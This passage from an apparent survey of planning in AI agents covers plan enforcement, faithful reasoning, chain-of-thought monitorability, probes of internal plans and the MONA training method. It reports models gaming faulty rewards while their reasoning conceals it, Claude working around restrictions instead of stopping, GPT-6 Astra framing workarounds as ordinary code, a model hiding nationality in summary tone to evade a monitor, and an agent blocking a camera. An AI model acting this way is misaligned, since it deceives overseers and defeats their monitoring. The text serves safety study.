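The cost and adaptation rows below each compare two results from a single experiment. The other two rows combine results from different experiments, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| | Scripted planning | Learned planning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No training, but a prompted GPT-5-mini orchestrator cost at least $0.18 a task (Mangannavar and colleagues) | $0.004 a task for a trained orchestrator, after six hours of training on eight processors (Mangannavar and colleagues) |
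| Validity | With LLM+P, a classical planner found correct plans for 85% to 100% of problems in five of seven kinds of robot task | A trained Qwen3 model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of problems in familiar PDDL domains and none in two new ones |
| Adaptation to a new job | The best add-on raised an untrained model's delivery profit from −3.07 to 3.36 (Chen and colleagues) | GRPO raised the same model's profit to 5.80, but adding ReAct then lowered it (Chen and colleagues) |
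| Suitable tasks | Repeated jobs on familiar sites, where learned code raised a 4B model's success rate from 6.7% to 45.3% (Li and colleagues) | Tasks that require recovery from mistakes, where training raised the share of FrozenLake games finished after an inserted error from 38.6% to 51.3% |

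## Reading, checking and steering a learned plan

A person or a validator can check a scripted plan before the agent acts, and the script can limit the agent to permitted steps. A learned plan offers less to check, because the agent may depart from the plan it writes or act without writing one.

Most of the experiments below used open models or small research networks on short tasks. The evidence on commercial models comes mainly from the companies that built them.

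### Enforcing a plan

In an ordinary agent loop, a model's written plan is just text in its context, whereas a plan-then-execute script enforces the plan. Oota and colleagues found that open models often departed from their written plans, and they also tested scripts that enforced those plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of tasks with a plan in its context, 84% when a script split the plan into subgoals for separate workers, and 92% when a script carried out several plans and a judge picked the best attempt. These scripts also gave the model extra workers or attempts, so the improvement didn't come only from following the plan.

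Enforcement makes an agent more predictable, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the plan is good. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and its grades hardly predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18. Most kinds of plan averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, a plan that reads well seems to be weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

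Checking whether a finished run followed its plan is also difficult. Two people and the rule-based checker judged the same 100 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the checker's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. The published figures for how often agents keep to their plans are therefore rough.

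A scaffold can also enforce limits, such as the €900 budget for the Lisbon trip, without enforcing a plan. But limits can have gaps. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Coding agents with altered plans

Changing an agent's plan can show whether the agent is following it or only doing what it would have done anyway. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Plan to Action* with 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. Its standard prompt tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. They ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan.

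A program sorted each action into a stage and gave each run a compliance score:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of the planned stages that occurred, and $POC$ is the share that first occurred in the right order. $PPF$ is 1 unless the agent added other stages. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops covers two of the four stages, so it scores $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$. Human labels matched the program's almost perfectly, probably because recognising a stage is easier than deciding whether an agent carried out a particular step.

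With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small, a coding model, still went through mostly the same four stages. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test but went through the other stages. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. Liu and colleagues attribute these habits to training. When the prompt put the reproduction test after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote the test first.

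The written plan had some influence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, although the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Those two models also wrote reproduction tests less often with a plan that omitted this step than with no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. Removing the validation stage, for example, hurt GPT-5 mini badly. The DeepSeek-R1 results are harder to interpret because the failures look more like trouble with the prompt than bad planning. The model produced malformed tool calls on 349 of 497 bugs without the reproduction stage, and on 413 when the prompt merely added a request for a summary.

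The standard plan also sometimes did harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan (11 to 34, depending on the model), though just 4 to 16 of these differences held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In the cases they read, the plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then got stuck trying to pass it.

Reminders might help because a plan's influence fades as the conversation grows. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes how to look for this by replaying the same run with and without the plan in its history and comparing the model's internal activity. The two versions also differ in length, and the agent's later thoughts may repeat parts of the plan, so a difference in activity doesn't necessarily come from the plan itself.

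### What written reasoning leaves out

Written thoughts can strongly affect what an agent does next. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested agents in grid worlds described in text. When they inserted the reasoning from one decision into another and made the model choose an action, its actions followed the inserted reasoning. This fits the Crafter experiment, where an agent that had never collected a diamond alone reached one by following a person's plan.

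But reasoning can steer an action and still leave out an important cause. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into prompts. When the models used a hint, they disclosed it well under 20% of the time. An agent booking a hotel in Lisbon might choose one because it was first on the page, then write that it chose it for the location.

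Longer tasks may reveal more of a model's planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row before it has to write something down, so any long chain of dependent steps must pass through its text. In a 200-turn task, at least some of the planning should therefore appear in the text, though people might not be able to understand it.

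A harmful action doesn't always need a long chain of reasoning, though. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often write down their intention to exploit a reward when the exploit takes several steps of reasoning, but often don't when it is simple. A reader of the Lisbon agent's thoughts would be more likely to spot an elaborate scheme to get round the budget than a careless click on a non-refundable fare.

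### Training against the wrong reward

Training on outcomes can make reasoning more readable at first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning sometimes became more informative early in such training, but this depended strongly on the training data. The experiment with hints showed a similar early improvement, followed by a plateau.

A faulty reward can have the opposite effect. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of each of three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. Both copies got the same prompts, but one got a reward that matched the instructions and the other got a reward that conflicted with them:

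- In the writing task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward paid for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward paid for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- In the coding task, the faulty reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

At the end of training, the models with the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of their answers on average. The rate was 5% for the other copies, which sometimes wrote partly working code by accident. A second language model, acting as a monitor, read the instructions and the reasoning to judge whether the model was pursuing a different goal, but it flagged only 18% of the exploits. In the writing task, some answers were three times as long as the limit, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

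Yan and Hewitt also scored the monitor by multiplying the share of misaligned models' attempts that it flagged by the share of the other models' attempts that it didn't flag. The average score was 0.17, while flagging half of all attempts at random would score 0.25, so the monitor flagged too few attempts in addition to lacking evidence. On the coding task, results for the gpt-oss models varied so much between training runs that a developer couldn't assume one readable run would be followed by another.

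None of these rewards scored the reasoning, so the models had no direct incentive to disguise it. They seem to have kept reasoning about the prompt while their answers shifted towards what the rewards favoured. However, each task called for only a single reply, and the rewards contradicted the instructions more openly than most real mistakes in reward design would.

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model look at attempts with different scores and guess what led to higher rewards. They tested the guesses on an untrained model, kept the one that raised that model's reward, and added it to the prompts during training. The trained models then discussed the actual reward, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The method improved the monitoring scores by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and nobody had to know in advance what was wrong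 with the reward.

Rewarding good explanations directly is a riskier remedy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward model receives only the text, so it can score a plausible explanation above a true one. On one narrow test of whether models mention the cues that influenced them, training on outcomes alone worked better than training with a score for the reasoning. OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong training pressure on its models' reasoning so that the reasoning stays informative.

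### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from different parts of its output. The tests include planting a hint and asking the monitor whether the hint changed the model's answer. Monitors did better when models reasoned at greater length, and far worse when they saw only actions and final answers.

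GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did worse on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both sets, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

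The wording of the reasoning also mattered for monitoring. In coding tasks that the models couldn't complete honestly, Sol tended to describe a workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because on two tests its answers more often cited the hints that had influenced them. But a monitor given the reasoning, actions and final answers together still generally did worse with Astra.

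The cause of the decline isn't settled. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's network uses "recurrent depth", which lets the model do some reasoning without putting it into words. That would weaken the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text, since the network could do more steps before writing anything. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. These tests compare finished products, so they can't separate the two explanations or show what reinforcement learning contributed.

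### Plans inside the network

If an agent plans without writing the plan down, a researcher has to look for the plan in the network's activity. The clearest example is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a small network trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning on 250 million moves. The network was not a language model and had no separate component for simulating the game.

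Some probes were trained to predict whether the agent would step onto each square of the board again, and from which direction. Others were trained to predict whether it would push a box off each square, and which way. Both kinds did much better with the network's internal activity than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes a route changed before the agent moved, possibly because the network had detected an obstacle.

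To test whether these internal routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the activity at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the activity for the square at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ is the direction that a probe associates with a prediction such as "the agent will never step here". They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route:

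| Edited plan | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 31% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The internal plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, which gave it more time to compute.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning over many moves without any written plan. It is less directly relevant to a booking agent. The Sokoban network received the whole board as input, and its internal layout matched the grid, so researchers knew where to look and what to look for. Nobody has a similar guide to how an agent might represent a trip to Lisbon. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic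 agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The best-known evidence of planning in a commercial language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In an example described in Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active. Suppressing the chosen rhyme at that point and inserting another changed how the line ended, but the same edit at other positions had no effect.

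Other models may not plan rhymes this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of open models, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they changed that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

A rhyme is also a very short plan, and the model's surroundings don't change while it writes the line. Okcu and colleagues studied a model that had to act in grid worlds, and found that editing its internal activity gave only limited control over its actions. For now, changing an agent's text looks like the more dependable way to redirect it.

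### Rewarding steps on a forecast

Another approach is to train an agent so that it has no reason to learn plans people can't follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes this as a defence against multi-step reward hacking. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its own. MONA credits an action at turn $t$ only with

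$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, because the overseer approves of actions that seem likely to help.

Suppose the Lisbon agent first writes a checklist of the traveller's needs and then makes bookings, which a program scores against that checklist. An overseer gives a full checklist 0.9 and a vague one 0.7. The bookings satisfy the full checklist 60% of the time and the vague one always. Under ordinary training with no discounting, the first step's expected return is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for the full checklist and 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 for the vague one, so the agent learns to write a vague checklist. Under MONA, the first step is trained only on the overseer's score of 0.9 or 0.7, so the agent learns to write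 the full checklist.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA removes it. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action. If the overseer mistakenly preferred the vague checklist, MONA would reinforce it too.

### Three experiments with MONA

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both training methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first.

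In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate high-quality tests. The pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

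In the second, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Both methods produced summaries that almost never triggered the monitor. But the model with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable description, while an otherwise identical English applicant got warnings about having little money left over. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely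 changed.

Someone reading a single summary would probably have noticed nothing wrong. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor didn't cause the problem.

The third experiment was a grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to consider enough future steps learned to block the camera with one box and score with both, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but over some range of lookahead it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

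The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and used the result as the approval. The summaries went back to encoding nationality, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. This requirement rules out many methods that make credit assignment more precise, including process rewards trained on repeated continuations.

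### What MONA may give up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have predicted a poor result from it, so MONA would probably not have reinforced it. If the agent could explain its choice before the overseer judged it, the overseer might approve some good plans that it would otherwise reject as too unusual, but the agent would also have a chance to win approval for bad ones.

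MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that checks for the expected tests and returns memorised answers. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer exploits, since the agent could have learned them elsewhere.

The language-model experiments had only two steps each. A software job with 200 turns would need a useful forecast for every turn, or for larger blocks of work that an overseer could still understand. The experiments did not measure how much this would reduce performance.

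In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to be most valuable when outcomes are hard to score and people can't be sure they are judging the agent's steps correctly. A booking agent whose costs a program can add up needs MONA less than an agent that helps write the tests for its own work.
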